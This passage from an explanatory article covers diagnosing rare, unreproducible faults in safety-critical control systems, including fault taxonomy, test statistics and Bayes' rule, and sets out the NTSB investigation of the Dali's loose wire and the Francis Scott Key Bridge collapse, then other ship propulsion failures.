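# Diagnosing rare, unreproducible failures in safety-critical control systems and learned controllers

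## Why some faults cannot be reproduced

A control system measures a physical quantity, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A sensor takes the measurement, a controller (today almost always a computer) calculates the response, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or rudder carries it out. Engineers call this a loop because each action changes the next measurement. Control loops steer ships, fly aircraft, brake trains and balance power grids, and they are safety-critical when a wrong action can kill someone.

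Engineers usually diagnose a failure in such a system by reproducing it, which means deliberately making it happen again by the same mechanism. If they can switch the failure on and off, they can find its cause and check that a repair works. But some systems fail once, cause harm, and then pass every test investigators run. The suspect part may be sound, or the tests may not have recreated the conditions in which it fails.

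### Fault, error and failure

Suppose a chemical plant cools a vessel using a thermometer, a computer and a valve that admits cold water. A solder joint in the thermometer's circuit has cracked. When the crack opens, the signal drops, and the computer stores a temperature of 60 degrees in memory while the vessel is at 90. The valve stays shut and the vessel overheats. The cracked joint is the fault, the false temperature in memory is the error, and the lack of cold water, which an operator could see from outside, is the failure.

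This section uses the terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying a fault therefore takes judgment. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. Many errors cause no failure because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, or because other sensors outvote the one that is wrong. A fault can lie dormant for years until a trigger (a condition or sequence of events) makes it produce a failure. According to the paper, most internal faults cycle between dormant and active states. A test run while a fault is dormant will not detect it.

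### Intermittent, transient and design faults

The cracked joint is an intermittent fault, a lasting defect that has an effect only under some conditions. The loose wire that caused the blackout of the containership Dali was another. A transient fault is a disturbance that passes and leaves the part undamaged. In a single-event upset, one energetic particle changes a stored bit. The next write to that memory cell clears the error, and no later examination of the chip will find anything wrong. A design fault is a mistake in the plans or the program, so every copy of the product has it. Spare computers that all run the same code give no protection against a software fault, because one fault can take down all of them, as Prokop points out in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*.

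The evidence an investigator can hope to find depends on the type of fault. An intermittent fault remains in the part and can be found if someone can provoke it. A transient fault may leave no trace in the part, in which case the only evidence is whatever the system recorded at the time. A design fault is present in the drawings, the source code and every other unit of the same design, so it can be found even if the accident destroyed the unit that failed.

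Authors use "intermittent" in different ways. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to both transient physical faults and hard-to-trigger design faults, because the two look alike from outside. The narrower meaning suits an investigator better because it separates defects that still exist from those that have gone.

### Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and Heisenbugs

Software does not crack or corrode, so all its faults are design faults, yet only some make a program fail in the same way every time. Programmers call these Bohrbugs, after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom. A Mandelbug, named after the chaotic Mandelbrot set, depends on such complex conditions that the program seems to fail at random. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) gives race conditions as the common example. In a race condition, the outcome depends on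 the order or timing of concurrent operations, and that order can change from run to run for reasons the user cannot see. A Heisenbug is a Mandelbug that disappears or behaves differently when someone tries to observe it.

A delay between a fault and the visible failure can also make the failure hard to reproduce, as Weiss and colleagues describe. A faulty step writes a wrong value into an internal variable, with no visible effect at first. The program later uses that value to compute a second variable, which is then wrong too. A routine update overwrites the first variable with a correct value before the second reaches the output and causes a visible failure. An engineer who freezes the program at that point finds the correct value in the first variable. Repeating the last few actions before the failure will not reproduce it, because the error began earlier.

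How common are such faults? Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that they make up most of what remains in mature software. Gray worked at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, and reasoned that reviews, testing and months of use weed out the faults that fail every time. The residue is rare cases such as a full disk, a lost interrupt or a race. To check, he read the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. The spooler ran as paired processes. When one process detected a fault it stopped, and its twin tried the operation again. If the twin failed as well, Gray counted a Bohrbug. He found one in 132 faults. (He called the other 131 Heisenbugs, where later authors would say Mandelbugs.)

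The ratio is very different in space-mission software. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults found in the on-board software of 18 missions run by NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Weiss and colleagues report that 61.4% of the 520 faults were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, estimated that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20 to 40% of the faults in one product in service, but complained that the definitions leave people confused about how to classify faults.

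Gray counted events in the field, while Grottke and colleagues counted faults, so their figures conflict less than they appear to. In the field, one elusive fault can cause many events, while a fault that occurs reliably is soon fixed and stops appearing in the log. Gray's figure also comes from one program by one manufacturer, and he acknowledged doing only one experiment. The NASA shares are the safer guide to the faults in a body of critical software. Gray's reasoning is still a fair guide to the faults that remain after years of testing, which are the ones accident investigators usually face.

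Gray concluded that a retry will usually succeed because the surrounding conditions will have changed slightly by then. Prokop, a NASA engineer, disagrees for aerospace. Her set of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 mostly involves spacecraft, launchers and aircraft. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output rather than stopping, and restarting generally did not fix this. Two assessment teams made these judgements in hindsight, and incidents that a retry had quietly fixed would rarely have entered the set. Even so, some actions cannot be retried, such as shutting down a lander's engine at the right height.

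Her collection also shows that testing can miss even a perfectly regular fault. In 2007 F-22 fighters on their first deployment crossed the international date line, which their software had not allowed for. The fault would have appeared on any flight across the line but on none over the continental United States, however many were flown.

### How a test misses a fault

The simplest reason is that the test lacks the conditions that trigger the fault. A repair bench is usually at room temperature and does not vibrate. A crack that opens when the metal is hot, or a pin that loses contact when an engine vibrates, will carry current normally on the bench. Avižienis and colleagues list temperature among the things that change how a component behaves. They also list load, because timing that was already tight becomes too tight above a certain level of traffic, which a lightly loaded test never reaches.

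A fault can depend on a system's history as well as its surroundings. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer made a small rounding error when it converted its clock reading, and the error grew the longer the system ran, until the computer looked for the missile in the wrong place. Engineers call this an aging-related bug. A freshly started Patriot would have passed a tracking test, and Prokop lists the case among those that a restart would have cleared.

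But a restart also clears the evidence. In Gray's timeline of a typical outage, the operator has about five minutes to copy the computer's state for later analysis before restarting it. A bank can wait that long, but the crew of a ship without power in a narrow channel will restart whatever they can as fast as they can. Repairing hardware can also clear the evidence, because unplugging a connector and plugging it back in may scrape the contacts clean and fix the fault before anyone has seen it.

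Engineers disagree about how far to rely on restarts. Grottke and colleagues argue that a retry may be enough to deal with a Mandelbug, without correcting the fault, and that preventive measures can hold off aging-related failures. In a reply on spinellis.gr, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis accepted retries if the system logs them, but objected to routine restarts because they hide latent faults. Restarts are good practice for keeping a service running, but Spinellis has the stronger argument when someone has to explain an accident, because nobody will look for a fault that was never recorded.

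Lastly, the test may alter the system. The simplest way to watch a program is to add statements that print its internal values. Weiss and colleagues estimate that each statement can take several milliseconds of processor time. When concurrent tasks share one output console, printing can also synchronize them and hide a race condition. Stopping the program at a breakpoint disturbs the timing even more, and can cause physical damage if the system is driving machinery. Course slides from Saarland University illustrate a Heisenbug, a fault that changes or disappears when observed, with a function a few lines long that returns a variable the programmer forgot to set. The function normally returns whatever value was in memory, but returns zero when run under a debugger.

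Some processors have dedicated circuits that record execution with far less disturbance. The recordings seldom last more than a few seconds, though, so an engineer has to predict when a failure will happen in order to capture it. Weiss and colleagues propose a monitor that continuously checks the system against rules for correct behaviour and saves the last stretch of recording as soon as the system breaks one. This works for failures that nobody can reproduce, provided the monitor was already in place and someone had written a rule that the failure breaks.

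### No fault found

When a crew reports a failure and a mechanic removes the suspect unit, but the unit passes its shop test, maintenance shops call the result "no fault found". The unit often goes back into stock and then into another vehicle. The label covers different situations. The unit may have an intermittent fault that the bench test did not provoke. The mechanic may have removed the wrong unit and left the faulty one, or a chafed cable, in place. A transient may have caused the failure and then ended. Or the crew may have misread a system that was working as designed.

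Software teams meet the same mixture. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, a 2025 survey, cites a count across four open-source projects in which developers could not reproduce what 13% to 24% of bug reports described. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021), in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, read 576 such reports from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming tool and identified 11 factors. Besides intermittency, these include reports that omit the steps to follow, faults that a recent release had already fixed, defects in somebody else's component, and requests for features that never existed. One Eclipse report described the program wrongly deleting a user's documents from a project's build path, but it lacked usable steps or logs, so the developers marked it with the standard tag "WORKSFORME" and dropped it.

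"Could not reproduce" therefore describes an attempt, and it is evidence about the product only to the extent that the attempt was good.

### Fault trees

When investigators cannot reproduce a failure, they can reason backwards from it. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the failure and works down to every combination of events that could cause it. For the overheated vessel, the top line reads "no cooling water while the vessel is hot". An OR gate sits below it because any one of three events would be enough: the valve jammed, the command never reached the valve, or the computer never sent one. Each of these has its own causes below it. If the plant has two thermometers and the computer acts on the higher reading, the computer gets a falsely low temperature only when both read too low, so the tree joins those two faults with an AND gate.

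The gates also determine how probabilities combine. Under an AND gate, the probabilities of independent events multiply, so two thermometers that each read falsely low one time in 1,000 will both do so one time in a million. If both thermometers draw power from one supply, their errors aren't independent and multiplying gives the wrong answer, so a careful analyst gives the supply its own branch. Under an OR gate, the probabilities of rare events roughly add.

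Investigators use the fault tree mostly as a list of possible causes. They use wreckage, recordings and tests to eliminate branches one at a time, and the remaining branches are the candidates. This method can fail because a clean test eliminates a branch only if the test would have shown the fault, and because the tree contains only causes that somebody thought of. In 40% of the incidents Prokop studied, the software lacked code for a situation nobody had foreseen. She classed 16% of the incidents as "unknown-unknowns", which reasonable effort could not have discovered in advance.

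### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that a fault shows itself with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the probability *p* of a failure in each trial is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 9.5% in 100 trials and 63% in 1,000. For a 95% chance, 0.999^*n* must fall to 0.05, which takes *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 trials. If each trial takes an hour, that is about four months of testing around the clock.

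The same formula can run in the other direction. After *n* trials without a failure, how high could the failure rate still be? The usual convention takes the rate at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials give a bound of 1%. The approximation is good for about a hundred trials or more, but poor for short runs. After ten clean trials, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule gives 30%. It takes about three million clean trials to show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million uses, so engineers have other methods for estimating very low failure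 rates.

The rule bounds the failure rate under the test conditions. If the joint opens only above 80 degrees and the bench is at 20 degrees, then *p* on the bench is zero, and a million trials without a failure provide no information about *p* in the plant.

### What a clean test proves

An investigator usually wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, given that it passed the test. That depends on how likely a fault seemed beforehand. Suppose that other evidence makes a part 70% likely to be faulty, that the test shows the fault in 20% of attempts when it is there, and that a sound part always passes. Out of 100 such parts, 70 are faulty, and 56 of those pass anyway. All 30 sound parts pass too. So 56 of the 86 parts that pass are faulty, and a clean test lowers the estimate from 70% to 65%.

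This is Bayes' rule, and the quality of the test does nearly all the work in it. Starting each time from 70%:

| Chance that one test shows the fault, if present | Probability of a fault after one pass | After five independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 53.8% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 18.9% | below 0.01% |

The right-hand column needs the word "independent" because five runs on the same cold bench all miss the same faults, so the last four may provide no evidence beyond the first.

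When a test consists of many trials, the repetition formula gives the value for the left-hand column. If a fault shows once in 1,000 trials, a hundred trials have a 9.5% chance of exposing it, so a hundred clean trials lower the probability that the part is faulty only from 70% to 68%. The full 2,995 clean trials would lower it to about 10%, which is still too high for a part going back into an aircraft.

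A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If sound parts never fail the test, one failure proves that the part is faulty. But an old machine may have several faults, so this one may not have caused the accident. To establish that it did, the investigator has to show that its mechanism matches the records and the wreckage.

### Learned controllers

All of this assumes a controller whose rules somebody wrote. A learned controller instead learns its mapping from inputs to actions by training on data; the main examples are automated-driving software and language models. Many of these systems choose their output partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which sometimes changes a close decision. A rerun may also differ from the original run without anyone noticing, whether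 in the exact timing of camera frames, the earlier turns of a conversation, or the version of the model, if the operator has since replaced it.

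## The containership Dali: a loose wire that failed again during testing

At 01:25 on 26 March 2024, the containership Dali was leaving Baltimore at about nine knots when it lost electrical power 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main engine shut down eight seconds later. The crew had two steering pumps running again within a minute, but at that speed a rudder does little unless a turning propeller pushes water past it. Four minutes and nine seconds after the power failed, the Dali struck a pier supporting the bridge's main span. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six members of a road crew working on the bridge died.

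The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, led the safety inquiry and published *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). The report traced the first blackout to one loose wire among thousands of similar connections on the ship. Investigators found the wire on 29 April, after running the ship in the same electrical configuration until the power failed again.

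### A breaker that needs power to stay closed

The Dali's generators fed a high-voltage circuit. A transformer, TR1, stepped the voltage down for a low-voltage circuit that powered the lights, the steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine. TR1 had one circuit breaker on its high-voltage side, HR1, and another on its low-voltage side, LR1. A second transformer, TR2, could do the same job through its own breakers, HR2 and LR2.

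HR1 had an undervoltage release, a coil that opens the breaker when it loses power. A control circuit supplied the coil with 110 volts through a series of contacts and wires. An operator could open HR1 by turning a switch that interrupted this circuit, and a wire coming loose anywhere along it had the same effect. The ship's power management system raised alarms only for abnormal conditions, which did not include a breaker opening in this way. The alarm log for 26 March therefore contained many alarms set off by the blackout but none that indicated its cause.

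### Waiting for the blackout to recur

The tests began while the Dali was still trapped in the wreckage of the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB: Finding Loose Wire in Dali's Switchboard Took a Month* (2025). NTSB and Coast Guard investigators worked on board with the ship's owner, Grace Ocean; its operator, Synergy Marine; and its South Korean builder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries. Singapore, where the ship was registered, and ClassNK, the society that certified it, also sent representatives.

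On 1 April, investigators tried to restore the electrical system to its state at the start of the accident. Breaker HR1 would not close, and they had to wait for a breaker specialist from Hyundai.

On 10 April, with the specialist present, HR1 worked several times. It then tripped with an alarm while the team was switching from TR2 to TR1, and would not close. That had not happened during the accident, and Hyundai judged it a false alarm caused by the current surge from frequent switching. The examination ended without an explanation for the blackout. Before leaving, the team closed HR1 and LR1 and left TR1 energized to see whether the power would fail again.

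It failed two days later, without warning, while nobody was touching the breaker. The crew restored power through transformer TR2, which they left running until a third Hyundai team arrived on 22 April.

This time, on 24 April, the engineers connected two power analyzers at LR1 to record its electrical conditions, examined both breakers and put TR1 back into service. The crew started various equipment to change the load, and the analyzers detected nothing abnormal. The team left everything running. Meanwhile, an independent laboratory had found no problem in the fuel samples, which ruled out another possible cause of the blackouts.

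At about 06:12 on 29 April, HR1 and LR1 tripped for a third time. The analyzer data suggested that the fault was upstream of the transformer. The engineers visually inspected LR1, on the downstream side, and checked each of its wires. They found no fault, so they moved on to HR1. It would not close, and its undervoltage release had no power. The contacts in the control circuit were sound, so the engineers tested the wires one by one and found a loose one at Terminal Block 381, a small plastic connector. When they pushed the wire back in, the release received power and HR1 closed.

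The method worked because this fault recurred often. TR1 cut out on 26 March after about 11 hours in service, on 12 April after two days, and on 29 April after just under five days. It therefore failed three times in roughly a week of running. Three events give only a crude estimate, but at that rate a one-hour test would have caught the fault less than 2% of the time. If the wire had lost contact only once a year, leaving the breaker closed for a few weeks would probably have revealed nothing. It also helped that the ship was trapped, so a blackout endangered nobody.

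The investigators were also lucky that the wire stayed out of contact on 29 April, so the engineers could find the break by testing. On the night of the accident, an electrician closed HR1 again within 58 seconds, so the wire must have regained contact by then. If it had reconnected after a few seconds on 29 April, the control circuit might have passed every check. A break in the same place would also explain why HR1 failed to close on 1 April.

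### The evidence against one wire

The circuit diagram showed that the wire could have caused the blackout. The wire, which the NTSB called Wire 1, was part of the path that carried 110 volts to the undervoltage release. If Wire 1 lost contact, HR1 would open without a prior alarm.

The investigators then tested this directly by pulling Wire 1 out of the terminal block while TR1 was running. HR1 and LR1 opened instantly, and the low-voltage circuit lost power. The logs of the relays that protect the switchboard recorded no trip. The test showed that a loose wire causes the same failure, by the same mechanism and with the same absence of warning. But pulling that wire would black out any healthy ship with the same circuit, so the test alone could not establish that the wire was loose on 26 March. The two unprovoked trips are better evidence that it was, because they happened on the same ship,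 in the same configuration, before anyone had disturbed the connection.

In May the NTSB took the terminal block and short lengths of the two wires to its laboratory. In this type of block, a spring clamp holds each wire. An installer pushes the spring back with a tool, inserts the wire and lets the spring close on it. Each wire ends in a ferrule, a small metal tube crimped over the bare strands, with a blue plastic collar behind it.

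Under the microscope, the ferrule on Wire 1 had a dent at its tip where the clamp had pinched it. Scrape marks and smeared metal indicated that the ferrule had then backed out of the clamp. Electrical arcing, which happens when current jumps a gap, had damaged the end of the ferrule and the outer face of the clamp. The NTSB concluded that the tip had been resting against the closed clamp. In that position it could conduct well enough to keep HR1 closed, but nothing held it there, and a slight movement could break the contact.

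Wire 1 had five gouges along its ferrule. The NTSB attributed the one at the end to the original installation and the other four to the tests, in which engineers had pulled the wire out and replaced it several times. Pulling out a live wire can also cause a spark, and the April blackouts may have caused other sparks, so the arcing damage cannot be dated to the night of the accident. The position of the damage is more informative than its age, because a properly inserted wire would not be expected to arc against the outside of a closed clamp.

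The laboratory opened and closed the clamp once in a new block of the same model. This left scratches and a gouge like those inside Terminal Block 381, so the NTSB could dismiss the original marks as normal for installation. X-rays showed no debris that might have blocked the wire. In June an investigator visited the Cezanne, another ship run by Synergy, to compare its switchboard with the Dali's, and took a wire of the same type as a control sample. A service engineer hired by Synergy inspected the switchboards of the Dali, the Cezanne and a third ship, the Saltero, and found no other loose wires.

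The Dali had no further reported trips of HR1 between the repair and November 2025, when the NTSB published its findings. If the fault had remained, even one month of service without a trip would have been very unlikely at the earlier rate of failure.

### How a label loosened the wire

During construction, Hyundai had heat-shrunk a printed sleeve onto each wire in the switchboard to identify the wire's terminal block. On Wire 1, the sleeve sat too far forward and covered the whole blue collar, making the end of the wire too thick to go fully into the block. As a result, the clamp gripped only the tip of the ferrule.

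To check this, NTSB engineers put both of the block's wires into a new block, opened up so they could see inside. Wire 3, the neighbour of Wire 1, reached the bottom, but Wire 1 could not. The comparison was not quite fair, because Wire 3 had lost its sleeve when the team removed it from the ship, and that sleeve had covered most of its collar. But Wire 3 had a clamp mark further up its ferrule than the original mark on Wire 1, which indicates that it had gone in deeper on the ship too, with its sleeve in place.

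The NTSB could not determine whether Wire 1 slipped out of the clamp at the moment of the blackout or earlier. TR1 had been out of use for at least seven months until the day before the accident, and during that time a bad connection in its breaker circuit would have been dormant, with no visible effect. Synergy's crew had completed a six-monthly switchboard inspection on 23 March, three days before the accident, but their instructions did not cover individual control wires. Checking thousands of them by hand would mean shutting systems down and could loosen good connections.

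The NTSB suggested using infrared cameras instead, because a poor contact heats up when current passes through it. It said only that a camera "may have" identified the loose wire. That caution seems right, because an inspection while TR1 was idle might have found no heat.

### Four blackouts with three causes

The Dali lost power four times in about 11 hours, and it would be natural to suspect a single fault. The NTSB found three separate causes:

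| Blackout | Cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March, 14:20, in port | A crew member accidentally closed a generator's exhaust damper | A second generator started; the electrician closed HR1 and LR1 |
| 25 March, 14:27, in port | The second generator ran short of fuel because its pump had not restarted | The first generator restarted; the crew closed HR1 and LR1 |
| 26 March, 01:25:00, under way | Wire 1 lost contact and HR1 opened | The electrician closed HR1 and LR1 after 58 seconds |
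| 26 March, 01:27:04, under way | Two generators ran short of fuel because their pump had not restarted | A third generator started; the electrician closed HR2 and LR2 after 32 seconds |

The NTSB concluded that the blackouts in port did not result from defective equipment and did not affect the ship's fitness to sail. They may still have mattered indirectly, because the crew brought TR1 and the circuit containing the loose wire into service while recovering from them.

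Three features of the Dali's set-up made the tripped breaker much more serious than it had to be. First, the crew had set the transformer breakers to manual, so the ship stayed dark for 58 seconds. In automatic mode, TR2 would have taken over after about 10 seconds. On 29 April the breakers were in automatic mode, and TR2 did take over.

The main engine was also set to shut down if its cooling water lost pressure, which happened as soon as the blackout stopped the cooling pumps. Shutting down protects the engine, but it left the ship without propulsion in a narrow channel. The bridge team could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds, but the NTSB considered that unrealistic in the dark with dozens of alarms sounding. The setting dated from one classification society's rules, which no longer applied after the ship moved to another society.

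The third was the fuel supply. Two generators were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, which the builder had installed to clean out fuel pipes during maintenance. Unlike the proper supply pumps, it had no backup and did not restart by itself when power returned, so someone had to go two decks below the control room to start it. The crew had relied on it for at least seven months. After the first blackout on 26 March, the pump stayed off, the generators lost fuel pressure, and the second blackout followed. The NTSB found that the proper pumps would probably have prevented the second blackout.

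Another failure that night remains only partly explained. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to supply power, although international rules allow only 45. In every later test it connected in time. The generator could not start until a switch registered that the damper controlling air flow through its radiator was open. The NTSB thought the switch had probably not registered this in time, "due to unknown circumstances". The investigators called this explanation only "likely" because, although the design could produce such a delay, the delay never recurred and they found no damaged part.

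### What the voyage data recorder missed

Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The Dali's had a battery that powered the bridge microphones during a blackout, but not the unit that stored speed, heading, rudder position and other readings. The recorder stopped storing these readings three seconds into the first blackout and resumed when power returned. The satellite navigation and some other instruments had their own backup power and were still producing data, but the recorder did not store it and the rules did not require it to.

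The sound recordings were also hard to use. The recorder mixed several microphones into single channels, so the investigators could not separate voices from alarms. It captured only the bridge's side of telephone calls, so the NTSB never heard the engine room's replies. The manufacturer's software gave access to only about 36 hours of data, although the recorder was required to hold 30 days' worth. To get the rest, engineers removed the memory and spent 36 hours downloading it at the manufacturer's premises in Texas. Six hours of audio came out as 2,160 one-minute files.

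The investigators could still reconstruct events almost to the second by combining the recordings with security-camera footage and alarm logs. But even a perfect voyage recorder would not have revealed the fault in Wire 1, because it records a ship's movements and conversation on the bridge, and the evidence was in a control circuit that no instrument on the ship monitored. Engineers brought aboard the analyzers that helped locate the fault.

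The NTSB asked the Coast Guard and the American National Standards Institute to press for international rules that would keep data recording through a blackout, separate the microphones, capture engine-room calls and make the files easier to export.

### What "probable cause" covers

The NTSB's probable cause, its formal statement of what most likely caused the accident, was that the badly placed label led to a loose wire, which cut the Dali's power and left the ship without propulsion or steering close to the bridge. The contributing factors were the short time available for recovery, the bridge's lack of protection against large ships, and the lack of any quick way to warn the road crew.

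The flushing pump is in neither list. The NTSB called the crew's use of it inappropriate and Synergy's oversight inadequate, but classed the pump among safety problems that had not caused the first blackout. Its absence from the probable cause does not mean it was harmless. The probable cause statement is meant to help prevent accidents and does not settle legal liability. Judge James Bredar, who was to hear the civil claims over the collapse, ruled that the NTSB's final report would not be admitted as evidence, according to CBS News' *Dali owner fights negligence, liability claims with Maryland's Key Bridge trial approaching*.

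The NTSB's recommendations covered more than the probable cause. It asked Hyundai to correct how it fits labels, and WAGO, which made the terminal block, to warn customers that a misplaced label can keep a wire from going in. It asked Synergy to adopt infrared inspections, keep the transformer breakers in automatic mode, stop using flushing pumps to supply fuel to generators, and make sure that engines of the same type as the Dali's do not shut down when cooling pressure drops. It also asked the Coast Guard to study how large ships with one engine could keep propulsion and steering after a failure.

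### Who is to blame

Grace Ocean and Synergy sued Hyundai in July 2025, claiming it had designed a switchboard whose wiring connections "were not secure" and "could not be verified as secure", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Dali's Owners, Operator Sue Hyundai Claiming Manufacturing Defect*. Hyundai answered that the companies were trying to shift the blame for their own failings, according to Law360's *GRACE OCEAN PRIVATE LIMITED, et al v. Hyundai Heavy Industries Co., Ltd*.

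The physical evidence supports the owner's complaint about workmanship more than its complaint about design. The label was attached at Hyundai's yard, but the NTSB found that the wire and ferrule were the right size for the block, and it found no sign that the block would fail to work as designed. The complaint about verification has some support, because Hyundai recommended periodic checks of the connections without giving practical guidance on how to do them.

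CBS News reported that at a hearing in May 2026, the owner's lawyers tried to introduce an inspection report, completed after the Dali left Baltimore, on vibration problems that could have worked the wire loose. This is compatible with the NTSB's account, in which any movement of the ship could have broken the weak contact, but it does not replace the label as an explanation. The wire lost contact twice in April while the ship was stationary, so these failures did not require the vibration of a voyage, although machinery on board was running.

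A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the suit on 3 August 2026 without deciding whether the switchboard was defective. He held that South Korea, where most of the witnesses and evidence are, was a more suitable place to hear it (The Daily Record, *Key Bridge collapse*, 2026). The companies had earlier settled claims over the ship's construction for $170,800, and the judge did not rule on whether that settlement covered the collapse. Hyundai called the suit meritless. On 28 October the owner and manager told an appeals court that the judge was wrong to dismiss the suit (Chiem, *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*, 2026).

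Federal prosecutors have focused on the pump. In May 2026 they charged two Synergy companies and a shore-based superintendent with offences including conspiracy and obstruction. The indictment alleges that employees knew the pump was a hazard and hid its use by falsifying inspections and giving the NTSB false documents, according to CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship*. Kelly Hayes, the US attorney for Maryland, argued that with the proper pumps the Dali would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge, quoted in CBS News' *Judge dismisses Dali owner's lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse*.

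Hayes's claim goes further than the NTSB's findings. The proper pumps would probably have kept the power on from 01:25:58, a little over three minutes before the impact. But the main engine had already stopped, and the rudder was of little use without it. The claim therefore depends on whether the crew could have restarted the engine and turned the ship in those three minutes, and the NTSB did not find that they could. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, wrote separately that Synergy's safety management system had exceeded international requirements and that the requirements were at fault.

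Prosecutors charged the Dali's chief engineer in June with failing to report hazardous conditions. He has since reached an agreement that could spare him a conviction, according to a Baltimore Banner report cited in CBS News' *Dali chief engineer blocked from returning to U.S. after trip to India*. The two Synergy companies pleaded not guilty to all counts on 31 July 2026, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026), and their trial is due to begin on 4 October 2027.

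## Three ships whose faulty systems later tested as sound

The Dali's loose wire failed twice more while investigators were observing the ship. In three smaller accidents, by contrast, the failed system later passed tests. Each ship had lost control of its thrust while approaching a berth or a lock. Engineers on the Canadian ferry Coastal Inspiration identified the faulty part but never learned what was wrong with it. On the British ferry Uriah Heep, nobody could find a faulty part. The crew of the bulk carrier Atlantic Huron believed technicians had found and repaired a fault, but the ship failed again nine days after the first failure.

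### Coastal Inspiration: a false overload

The Coastal Inspiration carries cars and passengers across the Strait of Georgia in British Columbia. It has a bridge, a rudder and a controllable-pitch propeller at each end. The propellers turn at a constant speed, and the crew changes the amount and direction of the thrust by twisting the blades on the hub. At sea only the stern propeller runs. Before docking, the crew also starts the bow propeller and uses it as a brake.

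On 20 December 2011, the master moved the bow propeller's handle to slow the ferry as it approached the Duke Point terminal, but the blades did not respond. The stern propeller was still pushing the ferry forward, and it hit the berth at about 5 knots. Of the 377 people on board, 16 suffered minor injuries. Repairs closed the berth for 122 days.

Running both propellers can use more electricity than the ship's generators can supply, so a protection module monitors the generators and limits the blades' pitch when the load gets too high. The load signals reach the module through isolating amplifiers, which remove electrical noise and should leave the signal's voltage unchanged. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Striking of berth*, one of these amplifiers malfunctioned and made the module act as if the generators were overloaded. The module then blocked the commands from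 the bow handle. The only sign on the bridge was a "Power Limited" light that stayed on, and the crew was used to seeing that light in normal operation.

### Finding the amplifier by replacing it

The fault was still present after the crash, which made it much easier to find. Two other masters came aboard and found that the bow handle still did nothing, but that the push buttons moved the blades in emergency mode. The buttons operate the hydraulic valves directly, so the valves and blades were sound and the fault was somewhere in the normal control path. By the next day BC Ferries was blaming an electronics malfunction, according to Professional Mariner's *BC Ferries says electronics glitch likely caused hard landing at dock*.

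The company's engineers compared the readings on the propulsion display with the ship's wiring diagrams, which led them to one amplifier. They replaced it with another of the same type, and the handle worked again.

Substituting a part is a persuasive test because it changes only one component, but it can mislead because unplugging the old part may itself clear an intermittent fault. Putting the old part back to see whether the failure returns would guard against this. A technician from the company that had installed the system ran a similar check by testing the old amplifier on board. He applied a range of input voltages, and the output always differed from the input by 6 volts. A loose connection elsewhere in the switchboard would not easily explain a constant error. If the output was 6 volts too high, the load would have looked larger than it was, which matches the false overload.

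After that, the fault became harder to reproduce. The amplifier passed a static test at a local laboratory. When the laboratory applied an external magnetic disturbance, the amplifier's output went outside its specification and the unit began to overheat, so the staff stopped the test. They then tried the amplifier on the ship again and could not make it malfunction. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada later tested it in its own laboratory, alongside two other units of the same model for comparison. All three worked as designed, but all had traces of contamination from manufacturing, and the laboratory could not tell whether this had contributed to the malfunction.

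The deviation in the magnetic test may be normal for the model, since the report does not mention anyone trying the same disturbance on a sound amplifier. Magnetic fields from the switchboard, which feeds large electric motors, could have contributed to the failure, but they cannot be the whole explanation because the replacement worked in the same position. Overheating may also have altered the amplifier before the final comparison. The contamination is weak evidence because the two sound units had it too.

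The earlier results still stand, even though the amplifier later tested as sound. A technician had already measured the fault in this unit, and passing a test that seldom provokes a fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent. The board was therefore justified in listing the amplifier's malfunction as a cause without a "probably", and in leaving the physical reason open. But each of the ship's two propulsion switchboards contained seven isolating amplifiers, and without knowing the reason, nobody could say whether the other 13 had the same weakness.

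### Uriah Heep: a deflector that did not come down

The Uriah Heep was a small ferry driven by a water jet. An engine-driven impeller pushed water out through a nozzle at the stern, and turning the nozzle steered the ferry. The engine did not reverse, so to go astern the skipper lowered a deflector into the jet to redirect the water forwards. If the deflector stayed up, a skipper who increased engine speed to stop would make the ferry go faster.

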